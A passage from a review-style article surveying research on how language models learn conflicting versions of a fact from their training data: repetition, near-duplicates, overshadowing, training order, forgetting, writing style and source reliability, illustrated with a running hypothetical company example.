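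A more recent study covers much larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references automatically. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, they fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality. The proposed reason is that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep apart, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less noise. The data fit this account but don't single it out. S is also a rough measure of repetition, because a topic with more papers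 has more separate facts to learn as well as more mentions of each.

### Support for one answer is not a contest between two

These four studies count the support for one correct answer and measure whether the model produces it, so none of them tests two rival versions of a fact. Gottesman and colleagues chose a single snapshot of Wikipedia partly to minimize contradictions. Krestnikov points out that the link between frequency and accuracy also can't explain why a model would prefer one of two equally frequent answers. The ConflictBank runs did train models on rival claims, but didn't control the ratio between them for each fact.

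If Marsh were the only Tarnbrook chief executive named in the corpus, with 60 mentions, Christoph and colleagues' curve for their best model would give a 46% chance of recall. If Tait were the only one, with 30 mentions, the chance would be 42%. Halving the mentions therefore lowers the chance by only about four percentage points when a fact has no rival. But when the corpus contains both names, a frequency-matching model that always gives its likeliest answer never returns Tait.

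The counting methods would also need to change. All three studies that count individual facts check whether two names appear near each other, not what the text says about them. A news story reporting that Tait has replaced Marsh at Tarnbrook Pumps would add one to both Marsh's count and Tait's, although it supports only Tait as the current chief executive. The best articles about a changed fact often mention both versions.

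### How near-duplicates add up

If a corpus contains many slightly different copies of a page, it isn't obvious how many exposures they amount to. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy of a passage contributes to a model's memory of the original.

The researchers generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and chose about half at random to plant in a set of public-domain books. Each planted passage appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens changed. They continued training an existing model on the books, then used the model's probabilities to try to tell the planted originals from the passages they had left out. The better this works, the more the model has memorized. They repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies of each passage to find how many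 exact copies would have the same effect as the altered ones.

The result is a ratio, ρ, where 1 means an altered copy contributes as much as an exact one and 0 means it contributes nothing.

| Change to each copy of a 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
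| Whole passage paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The abstract's figure of "as much as 0.8" is therefore near the top of the range and applies to light edits. When a tenth of the tokens are replaced, two altered copies together have somewhat more effect than one exact copy.

Conflicting near-duplicates often differ by only a word or two, and an earlier experiment by the same team comes closer to that case. In *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), they scored how reliably they could detect a planted passage, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The score was 0.59 for a single copy and 0.90 for ten exact copies. With altered copies, it was 0.89 when they had one token changed and 0.87 when they had four.

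Exact counts can therefore understate how often a passage appears in a model's training data. Shilov and colleagues took passages that appear about 1,000 times word for word in SlimPajama, a large web corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. They estimated that, in addition to these exact copies, each passage had around 4,000 near-copies that differed from it by at most 14 edits. But many near-copies are not rival versions. Some, for example, are Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow the same template but describe different places.

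ρ is the wrong measure of how much support each version has. Suppose each altered Tarnbrook page contributes 0.8 of an exact copy. The Marsh page then has the equivalent of 92 copies (60 exact ones plus 0.8 × 40), the Tait page has 86, and the misprinted page has 82. The model would memorize the three pages almost equally well. But the pages reinforce one another only where their wording agrees. They disagree on the name, where the split is still 60 for Marsh, 30 for Tait and 10 for the misprint.

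The experiment can't show what happens at that point, because ρ reflects a whole passage and not one contested word. In a variant, the researchers changed the same positions in every altered copy, so only one copy in ten kept the original tokens there. This made little difference to ρ. They also drew the replacements at random for each copy, so no single replacement became common.

The low values for paraphrases also need careful interpretation, because the test measures memory of a particular string of tokens, and a paraphrase shares fewer of those tokens than an exact copy does. Sixty rewordings of one Tarnbrook sentence may therefore add little to a model's memory of that sentence but still help it considerably to learn who runs the company.

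### How a common association displaces a rare one

Repetition can affect a model's answer even when the question specifies which answer is wanted. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model associated the country so strongly with its leader that the word "singer" had too little effect.

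Their experiments use pairs of statements that share most of their wording. "Happy New" leads to "Year", for instance, while "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". If the first is much more common, a model may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Zhang and colleagues measure this by dividing how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt by how often it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is correct. They relate this rate, R, to three variables:

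- P, the relative popularity, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- L, the relative length, is the length of the whole rare prompt divided by the length of the part that makes it distinctive.
- S is the number of weights in the model.

To isolate each variable, they trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, and used models with between 160 million and 13 billion weights. In each case R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the variable. For popularity,

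$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where α and P_c are constants found by fitting, and the formulas for L and S have the same form. The team then used the fitted lines to predict errors in models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language, covering subjects such as times, locations and logic. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average.

They suggest that the model stops using the distinctive words and answers from the shared ones alone, giving whichever answer followed them most often. L matters because a short distinctive part is easier to overlook. The model may still retain the rare answer, since the researchers could often recover it. They found the words that the model was neglecting, removed them from the prompt, and subtracted the resulting predictions from the original ones. On one of their test sets, this raised Llama-2's accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8%.

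The finding that larger models overshadow more is compatible with Christoph and colleagues' finding that larger models know more rare facts. R concerns only rare facts that share their wording with a common one, and it depends on the ratio of the common fact's mentions to the rare fact's. A fact with thousands of mentions can still be overshadowed by one with a hundred times as many.

Most pairs in these experiments are compatible; for example, New Year and Groundhog Day both exist. The rival Tarnbrook pages make incompatible claims, and the question "Who is the chief executive of Tarnbrook Pumps?" contains nothing that points to Tait. The law applies more directly if the question includes a date. In "2024: The chief executive of Tarnbrook Pumps is", only the first of eight words favors Tait, so L is 8 (counting words rather than tokens). If the model neglects that word, it will answer with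 the majority name, Marsh, even if it has learned that Tait took over. This is an extrapolation, because Zhang and colleagues did not test dated versions of one fact in this way.

### Medical verdicts that changed

Medicine is a natural test case because new research regularly overturns old advice that stays online. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test from systematic reviews of medical evidence published by Cochrane, which updates many of its reviews. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may help, though the benefit may be small.

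MedRevQA contains 16,501 questions with verdicts, drawn from Cochrane review abstracts published from 2000 to the start of 2024. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The dataset includes 1,535 groups of reviews that addressed the same question. The verdict changed in 512 of these groups, which form a second dataset, MedChangeQA. It records the latest verdict and the one before it.

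Eight models answered the 512 questions without any supporting documents. The first column of figures shows how often each model gave the outdated verdict. The other two give macro recall, the proportion of questions answered correctly for each of the three verdicts, averaged over the three. One column counts the outdated verdicts as correct, and the other counts the latest ones.

| Model | Gave outdated verdict | Macro recall, outdated verdicts | Macro recall, latest verdicts |
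|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |

Vladika and colleagues attribute the outdated answers partly to repetition, since older findings have had more time to spread. To check, they searched Dolma, which they identify as the training corpus of OLMo 2, for the title of every review in MedRevQA. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

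### Did repetition cause the outdated answers?

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain much. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 random examples from the full dataset and judged 92% of the verdicts correct. They then checked and corrected all 512 questions in MedChangeQA.

Training cutoffs don't explain the pattern either. According to the paper, every model's cutoff was in 2023, and most of the latest verdicts are older than that. On the full dataset, the models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, so the decline began well before the cutoffs. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral were also further trained on medical publications. Vladika and colleagues say these included all the Cochrane abstracts in the dataset, but both models still gave the outdated verdict about 37% of the time.

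Weak medical knowledge is a more serious alternative explanation. A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time, and the models in the study gave it 32% to 41% of the time. A habit of answering "not enough information" could also produce figures like these. That was the outdated verdict in 237 of 512 cases and the latest verdict in 160. A model with no medical knowledge that always gave this answer would match the latest verdict 31% of the time and the outdated one 46% of the time, which is more often than any model in the study.

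Macro recall helps to distinguish knowledge of the verdicts from a bias toward one answer, because a model that always gives the same verdict scores exactly 33.3%, whichever verdict that is. By this measure, six of the eight models still score higher on the outdated verdicts than on the latest ones. The average is 37.6% for the outdated verdicts and 35.1% for the latest. With only 512 questions, each of these figures has a sampling error of around two points. The preference for older verdicts may be real, but it is small, and both averages are close to 33.3%, so the models have learned little about either set.

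Other evidence suggests that old reviews did affect the models. The researchers asked the models to explain their answers and read a large number of the explanations. Outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, and models often cited reviews that were many years old. This shows that the models had memorized something about those reviews, but it doesn't show that they did so because the corpus repeated the old verdict more than the new one.

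The Dolma search can't show that either, because it compares reviews from different years, not the old and new verdicts on the same question. If an update keeps the title of the review it replaces, a title search can't distinguish them. OLMo 2, the only model whose corpus the researchers searched, also had the lowest share of outdated answers. A direct test would count how many documents state the old verdict and how many state the new one for each of the 512 questions, then check whether outdated answers are more common when the old verdict outnumbers the new one by a larger margin.

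## Does the version learned last win?

Every training step changes the weights, and no further training follows the last steps to undo their effects. A version that appears only near the end of training therefore has an advantage that document counts don't show. This advantage was decisive in the *Future of Facts* experiment, where the training data switched completely from an old answer to a new one partway through. Real corpora rarely switch so cleanly, and the usual way of preparing them mixes old and new text.

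### What shuffling removes

Developers usually shuffle the documents within a stage of training, so that each batch is a random sample of the whole. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) traces the practice to classical statistics, where randomly ordered examples make it easier to prove that a method converges. Shuffling removes most of the link between a document's date and its place in the sequence, so a page from 2019 is as likely as a page from 2024 to appear in the last hour of training.

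If the 100 Tarnbrook pages are in random order, the last one has a 60% chance of naming Ruth Marsh and a 30% chance of naming Owen Tait. On average, 1.6% of training remains after the last Marsh page and 3.2% after the last Tait page. The most frequent version in a shuffled corpus therefore also tends to be the one learned most recently, so order gives the Tait version no advantage.

Training data has an order again when developers divide training into stages. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, describe the usual sequence as pre-training, mid-training and post-training. The first stage uses a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and later stages often contain more code, mathematics and other specialized material. Developers may also continue training a finished model on newer text, or fine-tune it on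 a narrow set of examples. In each case the added text comes last, whatever its date. A final stage that used a 2019 copy of an encyclopedia, for example, would put Marsh after Tait, even though a 2024 copy would name Tait.

### Invented careers, in order and out of order

To isolate the effect of order, researchers have to train models on the same documents in different sequences. Zhao and Zhu (2026) did this in *Specialists Learn Faster*, using short biographical records of invented people. They generated records of 25,000 people for the smallest model, which had 110 million weights, and of more people for the models with 350 and 682 million weights.

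Each person appears in 1,000 records dated between 2000 and 2024. Each record contains six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. The first two never change. In the median case, the university and field change three times and the employer and its city ten times. Each attribute has about fifty sentence templates, so many records of one person are nearly the same and differ only in a detail such as where that person works.

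Zhao and Zhu ordered the records in two ways, either keeping each person's records in chronological order or shuffling everything. For each order they made three corpora: one in which every record opened with its year ("In 2010,"), one in which half did, and one with no years. They trained models on each of the six corpora for five passes and questioned them during training. A dated question named a year, and any value the person held in that year counted as correct. An undated question named no year, and only the latest value counted as correct.

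The models trained on dated records in chronological order did well on whichever period they had just covered and poorly on the others. In each new pass, they relearned the early years and lost the late ones. The models trained on shuffled records were already doing well on all periods partway through the first pass, because each batch contained a sample of every period.

Both kinds of model had trained on the same sentences, which included the years. A chronological model that failed a question about 2005 had trained on hundreds of thousands of records that began with "In 2005,". It had answered such questions correctly earlier in training.

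### Why only shuffled training rewards attention to the year

The two kinds of model differ because the order of documents determines what is useful within short stretches of the training text. The average loss over the whole corpus doesn't depend on that order, so it can't explain the difference.

In the chronological corpus, about 99% of consecutive records of the same person agreed. After shuffling, only about 20% did. Zhao and Zhu turn this difference into a formula. They take a stretch of records and compare two predictors: one uses only the fact's identity, I (such as a certain person's employer), and the other also uses the year, Y. The difference between the lowest losses that the two can reach is

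$$R = H(V \mid I) - H(V \mid I, Y) = \mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid I)$$

where V is the value to predict and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains. MI stands for mutual information. Here it measures how much the year reduces uncertainty about the value once the fact's identity is known.

In the Tarnbrook Pumps example, suppose that every Marsh page opens with "2019", every Tait page opens with "2024", and there are no misprints. In a stretch with 60 Marsh pages and 30 Tait pages, using the year reduces a predictor's uncertainty about the name from 0.92 bits per page to zero. In a stretch with only Marsh pages, the name is certain even without the year, so the year doesn't improve the prediction. A model that trains on all the Marsh pages and then on all the Tait pages can therefore ignore the dates and replace one name with the other.

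In the 110-million-weight experiment, the year provided at most 0.01 bits of information per record in a chronological stretch and 0.69 bits in a shuffled one. This explains what training rewards but doesn't show what the models do internally. Zhao and Zhu therefore took 115 questions about past years whose answers differed from the 2024 answer. They ran each question once with the past year and once with 2024, then copied single activations from the 2024 run into the past-year run. If a copied activation shifts the answer toward the 2024 one, it carries information about the year.

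Both models processed the year, but the shuffled model used it strongly from the first layer, while the chronological model picked it up gradually and gave it much less weight. A shuffled model can therefore keep several versions apart by attaching each to its date, but only if the text supplies dates or other clues. When only the name distinguishes the Marsh pages from the Tait pages, shuffling again produces frequency matching.

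### Questions that name no year

Most people who ask who runs a company don't specify a year. A model trained on shuffled records answers such questions badly, even if it has stored the whole history. In Zhao and Zhu's tests, the smallest model trained on shuffled records, half of them dated, gave the latest value for only 25% of undated questions. A model that doesn't favor recent values would be expected to score low, since a person who has changed employers ten times has had up to eleven employers.

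They then trained this model further on records from its earlier training. For each person, they used 100 dated records from the whole period and 200 undated records from recent years. In one run they presented the recent records in chronological order, and in the other they shuffled all the records.

| Model | Latest value given for undated questions |
|---|---|
| Before the extra stage | 25% |
| After the stage with recent records in order | 93% |
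| After the stage with the same records shuffled | 22% |

The two runs used identical records, so order alone accounts for the difference of 71 percentage points. Accuracy on dated questions was still 98% after the chronological stage, because the training data still included the shuffled historical records. A similar experiment replaced people with invented software tools and years with version numbers. When the last four versions came in order, the model gave the newest details for 98% of undated questions, compared with 26% for a model trained with all versions shuffled.

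Zhao and Zhu also applied the method to Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model with 9 billion weights, using real facts such as who coaches a football club. Its accuracy on undated questions rose from 42% to 98%. Some of that gain must come from practice on the facts themselves, because accuracy on questions about past years also rose, from 40% to 99%. But on similar facts that the stage left out, the model got wrong about a quarter of the past-year questions it had previously answered correctly, whether or not the recent records were in order.

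### How much training a new version needs

The order of earlier training also affects how easily a model adopts a still newer version. Zhao and Zhu trained each finished model on a sentence that gave a person a new value, such as a new employer. They updated only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and stopped as soon as the new value overtook the one that had been most probable. The table gives the median number of steps this took.

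| Model size | Records without years: chronological / shuffled | Saving | Records with years: chronological / shuffled | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 51 / 88 | 42% | 53 / 73 | 27% |
| 350 million | 50 / 116 | 57% | 55 / 90 | 39% |
| 682 million | 49 / 118 | 58% | 54 / 87.5 | 38% |

The chronological models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps across comparisons that included the half-dated corpora and a second test, in which the sentence described a person absent from the training data. The advantage persisted with other optimizers, learning rates and starting weights.

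A formula predicts the number of steps from two quantities that researchers can measure before the update:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{D}{\eta A \lVert g_0 \rVert_1}$$

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new values. ‖g₀‖₁ is the size of the first gradient, which indicates how strongly the new sentence initially pushes the weights to change. η is the learning rate, and A is a constant the researchers fitted once. Predicted and observed steps correlated at 0.91 across 18 models trained from scratch and further-trained variants of them.

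The chronological model's larger gradient explains most of the reduction in steps. In the smallest pair without years, its starting gap was 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's, but its gradient was 2.82 times as large. By the formula, it should have needed 45% as many steps as the shuffled model. It needed 58%, partly because updates to the shuffled model speed up more as they proceed. The current version is therefore easier to replace in a chronological model. That helps when the new sentence is a correction, but a mistake can replace the current version just as easily.

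### Chronological training on real web pages

Web crawls are much less orderly than invented biographies because every crawl also collects old pages, so training on crawls in order doesn't mean training on facts in order. Fabre and colleagues tested whether the order of crawls still matters by training two models of the same design, each with 6 billion weights, on 2.5 trillion tokens each. They trained one on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in sequence, with about 315 billion tokens for each year, and the other on shuffled crawls.

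The test, KairosQA, contains 7,167 questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a basketball team. Every question names a year, and most of the wrong options are answers that were right in nearby years. Fabre and colleagues saved the chronological model after each year of crawls, which gave them eight models with different endpoints. Each model was most accurate on questions about the year just before its endpoint. The final model was relatively worse on older facts than on recent ones.

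The shuffled model's accuracy had local peaks at 2015 and 2020, then fell close to random guessing on questions about 2024, although its training data ran to 2024. Open models such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 showed the same decline on recent years. Larger models in the same family did better overall but still declined. Fabre and colleagues suggest that models trained on shuffled data recall older facts better because those facts recur in crawl after crawl. They didn't count the recurrences, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the link between repetition and recall.

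The two models differ in their training data as well as its order. The team had trained the shuffled model before the project began, on crawls from 2020 to 2024, so the chronological model had three additional years of crawls. Pages from 2025 are especially useful for questions about 2024, because people keep writing about events after they happen. The extra data may therefore exaggerate the final gap between the models, but it can't explain why the peak moved forward by a year each time the chronological model finished another year of crawls.

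The recency gain was also limited. When the final chronological model had to choose between two answers for 2024, it picked the right one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Popularity also mattered, because the model still needed enough text about the newest version. Its written answers were scored from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer, and they averaged about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the least popular half.

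### How an exposure fades

These experiments compare models at the end of a period or stage. In an earlier study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked the effect of single exposures step by step. They resumed the training of OLMo models from three saved points and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. Ordinary training text filled the rest of each batch.

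The probability of the inserted facts jumped after each exposure, then declined as training moved on to other text. The gains from repeated exposures accumulated because each new jump began before the previous one had faded completely. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the gains from both were similar.

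Chang and colleagues measured what fraction of the gain in log-probability remained t steps after its peak. This fraction fell in a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of t. For paraphrased passages and the 7-billion-weight model midway through training, their figures correspond roughly to

$$R(t) = 1 - 0.23 \log_{10} t$$

Each tenfold increase in steps after the last exposure removes another 23% of the original gain, so most of the loss comes early. The model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The line reaches zero at about 22,000 steps, or some 90 billion tokens, but Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 1,500 steps, so the later part of the line is an extrapolation.

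The researchers infer that a fact must recur before the probability it gained from its last appearance disappears, or the model will never accumulate enough probability to state it. Smaller batches shorten the time allowed between appearances. When the researchers cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, they estimated that the gain for the same kind of passage would disappear completely after about 2.5 billion tokens. They measured the threshold only on facts with no conflicting version, and they note that conflicts between old and new facts may change it.

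Suppose the model processes all 60 Marsh pages at one point early in training and all 30 Tait pages 100 steps before the end. Assume that each page adds one unit of log-probability to its own version, that each gain fades along the curve above, and that the remaining gains add up. Chang and colleagues didn't test the last assumption.

| Marsh pages: steps before the end | Fraction remaining | Marsh total (60 pages) | Tait total (30 pages) |
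|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| 1,500 | 0.27 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 4.8 | 16.2 |

Marsh stays ahead if the early pages come 1,000 steps before the end of training, is level with Tait at about 1,500 and is far behind at 10,000. At 10,000 steps, nine late Tait pages would be enough to outweigh sixty early Marsh pages. If the corpus is shuffled, the pages of both versions are spread over the same steps, so forgetting weakens both by the same fraction on average and Marsh keeps its two-to-one lead.

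The real balance could favor either name. The curve describes facts that fade while a model trains on unrelated text, but Tait pages would lower Marsh's probability directly, because the two names compete for the same place in the sentence. But developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of training, so each late page changes the weights less. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the learning rate at the latest of the three saved points was less than half the rate at the middle one.

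### Twenty facts in a row

Later text can displace an earlier fact even if it never mentions the same subject. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on twenty invented facts one after another. One fact described a metal that melts when it gets cold. Training on each fact started from the weights left by the previous one.

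The team compared training text that repeated the same statement in two fixed formats with text that gave 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the team asked new questions about the first nineteen. The model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of them correctly, and the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

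A further experiment casts doubt on the idea that varied examples make a fact more durable. The researchers trained models on one fact followed by ten others, and changed the type of text separately for the first fact and for the later ones. The table shows accuracy on the first fact at the end of training.

| Training text for the first fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
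|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the text for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 percentage points on average, while varying it for the first fact had no clear effect. Retention depended on how much damage the later training did.

One possible reason is that 24 steps on one repeated sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, a difference that O'Neill and colleagues point out but didn't control for. If that is the cause, a block of identical pages at the end of training could damage many unrelated facts, and a block of differently worded pages would do less harm. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of general tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on twenty facts.

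The wrong answers suggest that later facts interfered with the recall of earlier ones without erasing them. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, 69% of its wrong answers gave content from a fact it had learned later. Yet in the median case, the original statement still had 69% of the log-probability gain from its own training (the two figures match by coincidence). This experiment resembles fine-tuning more than pre-training, because the model trained on each fact alone for a while. The twenty facts also contradicted common knowledge but not one another, so the results show how later text interferes with earlier facts, and facts that directly contradict each other may behave differently.

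### When early training gets in the way

Early text sometimes keeps its influence. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report that it can impair what a small model learns later, an effect they call primacy bias. Their first experiments used simple image classifiers. Some networks began with correct labels and others with random ones, and then both groups trained for much longer on mostly correct labels. Small networks that began with random labels remained less accurate than those that began with correct ones, but the difference almost disappeared in sufficiently large networks.

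By the end, the small networks had largely stopped reproducing the random labels, but their early training still handicapped them. Harwani and Zheng found that small networks used more of the same internal units for both tasks, which suggests that the first task had occupied capacity that the second one needed.

They found a similar pattern in language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Each model spent the first half of training either on English or on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was the same for all models, with three quarters of the updates in English. At all three sizes, the models that didn't start with English ended with a higher loss on English text than those that did.

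This comparison doesn't isolate order as well as the biography study does. The models that began with English spent 87.5% of their training on it, while the others spent 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half was long enough for learning to level off, which would make the extra English less important. The models also trained on little text for their size. The largest processed about 1.4 billion bytes, or 1.4 bytes per weight, while Fabre and colleagues' web model processed more than 400 tokens per weight. The effect could be weaker or stronger in a full-scale run.

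Primacy bias also doesn't mean that the first version of a fact wins. The experiments switched between whole kinds of text, such as German and English, and never tested conflicting answers to the same question. If the effect does extend to single facts, a small model trained first on the Marsh pages might learn Tait's name less well, but it wouldn't necessarily keep answering "Marsh".

### A trace of training order in the activations

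If a model kept a record of when it learned each fact, it could use that record to prefer the latest version. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found that such a record exists, at least after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The sets covered different people, 16,000 in all. The researchers replaced every name with a made-up alias so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew.

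The researchers then asked the model about each alias and recorded its internal activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell aliases in the first set from those in the sixth. The probe was right about 90% of the time on aliases it hadn't trained on, compared with 50% by chance. The average activations for the six sets also lay along a line, in the order in which the model had trained on them.

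A set's position on this line partly reflects how recently the model trained on it. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the most recent end. But extra training on a set also pushed it in the same direction, so the signal mixes recency with repetition. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the probe still distinguished the first from the sixth about 63% of the time, even though the model had by then trained on both equally recently. The researchers found that simple properties, such as the strength of the activations or the model's confidence, couldn't fully explain the signal.

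A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. With further fine-tuning, a model trained on two datasets learned to report which one an alias came from, with about 80% accuracy on aliases not included in that fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models ordinarily use this information, and they leave contradictory training data to future work.

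Another of their tests is closer to the case of near-duplicate documents. The same people appeared in two training stages, with different questions in each. Probes could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and this weaker signal vanished after mixed training. The durable signal therefore seems to be tied to the subject as a whole. The Marsh and Tait pages describe the same company, so a trace of when the model last trained on Tarnbrook Pumps wouldn't reveal which name came last.

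## Can writing style, source or consistency outweigh repetition?

When two versions appear equally often and in shuffled order, neither repetition nor recency gives one of them an advantage. If a model still favors one, the reason must be how it is written, which source it names, or how well it fits the rest of the corpus. Experiments on balanced data have found such effects, but there is much less evidence that any of them can outweigh greater repetition of the other version.

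### Newspapers against novels

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of whether writing style affects which version of a fact a model prefers. They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two incompatible sets of details: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Five short biographies presented one set in one style, such as a newspaper's, and five presented the other set in a different style, such as a novel's. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all ten. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to two short, plain sentences, one for each version, and counted how often each version was more probable. A model with no preference would favor each version 50% of the time.

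| Comparison (wins for the first style) | All details | Birth dates | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
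| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 49.5% |

Formal styles beat informal ones, and correct spelling beat poor spelling, but much of the advantage came from birth dates. When the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, newspapers still won 64.8% of comparisons with novels. Their win rate fell to 57.0% on birth dates but rose from 63.7% to 83.5% on fields of study. These percentages count pairwise wins and don't measure shares of the probability.

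Other models showed the same tendency to different degrees. Pythia-6.9B favored newspapers over social media in 77.3% of comparisons, and two Chinese models trained on translated biographies did so in 57.2% and 60.1%. The preference grew with model size within the Pythia family.

One possible reason is that formal text is easier to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no conflicting versions, it learned the details faster from newspaper and scientific styles and reached higher accuracy. A newspaper biography might open with "Born on" and a date, while a novel uses several decorative phrases to give the date.

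Style is also of limited use for near-duplicates, which by definition share most of their wording. Spelling is more relevant, because a badly transcribed copy can be a near-duplicate of a clean one. But the misspellings in this experiment were in the surrounding words (such as "atended"), not in the contested details, so the result doesn't show whether "Ruth March" is at a disadvantage because it is a misprint.

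### A source that other texts support

Li and colleagues suspected that models favor newspapers because newspapers tend to agree with the rest of the pre-training corpus. To test whether agreement can create a preference, they invented newspaper names, which had no earlier reputation. Each biography opened with "According to" and one of these names, from either group A or group B.

For some people, the training data contained two conflicting biographies, one from each group, and several neutral biographies that named no source. The neutral biographies supported the two versions in a fixed ratio. For the others, it contained only the two attributed biographies, so each version appeared once. The researchers tested the model on this second set of people.

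When neutral support was split 5:5, each group's version won about half of the comparisons. As group A's majority grew, its version won more often for every kind of detail. At 9:1, the preference grew gradually and leveled off around the tenth pass through the data. The model had learned, from examples about one set of people, which sources other texts supported, and this affected its answers about a different set of people.

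The model also came to favor the better-supported side when the cue was a volume number instead of a name. In that run, every biography cited the same publication, with a volume number below 1,000 for one version and above 1,000 for the other. Agreement could also undo the preference for newspapers, which disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal neutral support and reversed when the novels had 9:1 support.

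The position of the source name may also matter. The model's internal representations of the two groups separated when the name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. A language model processes text in order, so a name in a page's footer can't help it predict a fact higher up.

An earlier experiment found a similar effect in GPT-3, a much larger model with 175 billion weights. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes 60 invented chatbots, each with conflicting descriptions from "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that matched one of the two outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

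| Chatbots whose unattributed descriptions matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the last row, neither outlet is more reliable than the other, so the 60% gives a rough idea of how far a result can be from an even split without any real cue.

### Trust that carries over to later training

In both experiments, the model trained on the evidence about sources and the contested facts together. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* to test whether a source's record changes how much a model later learns from it.

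Researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Separate questions and answers gave facts about the alias, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did.

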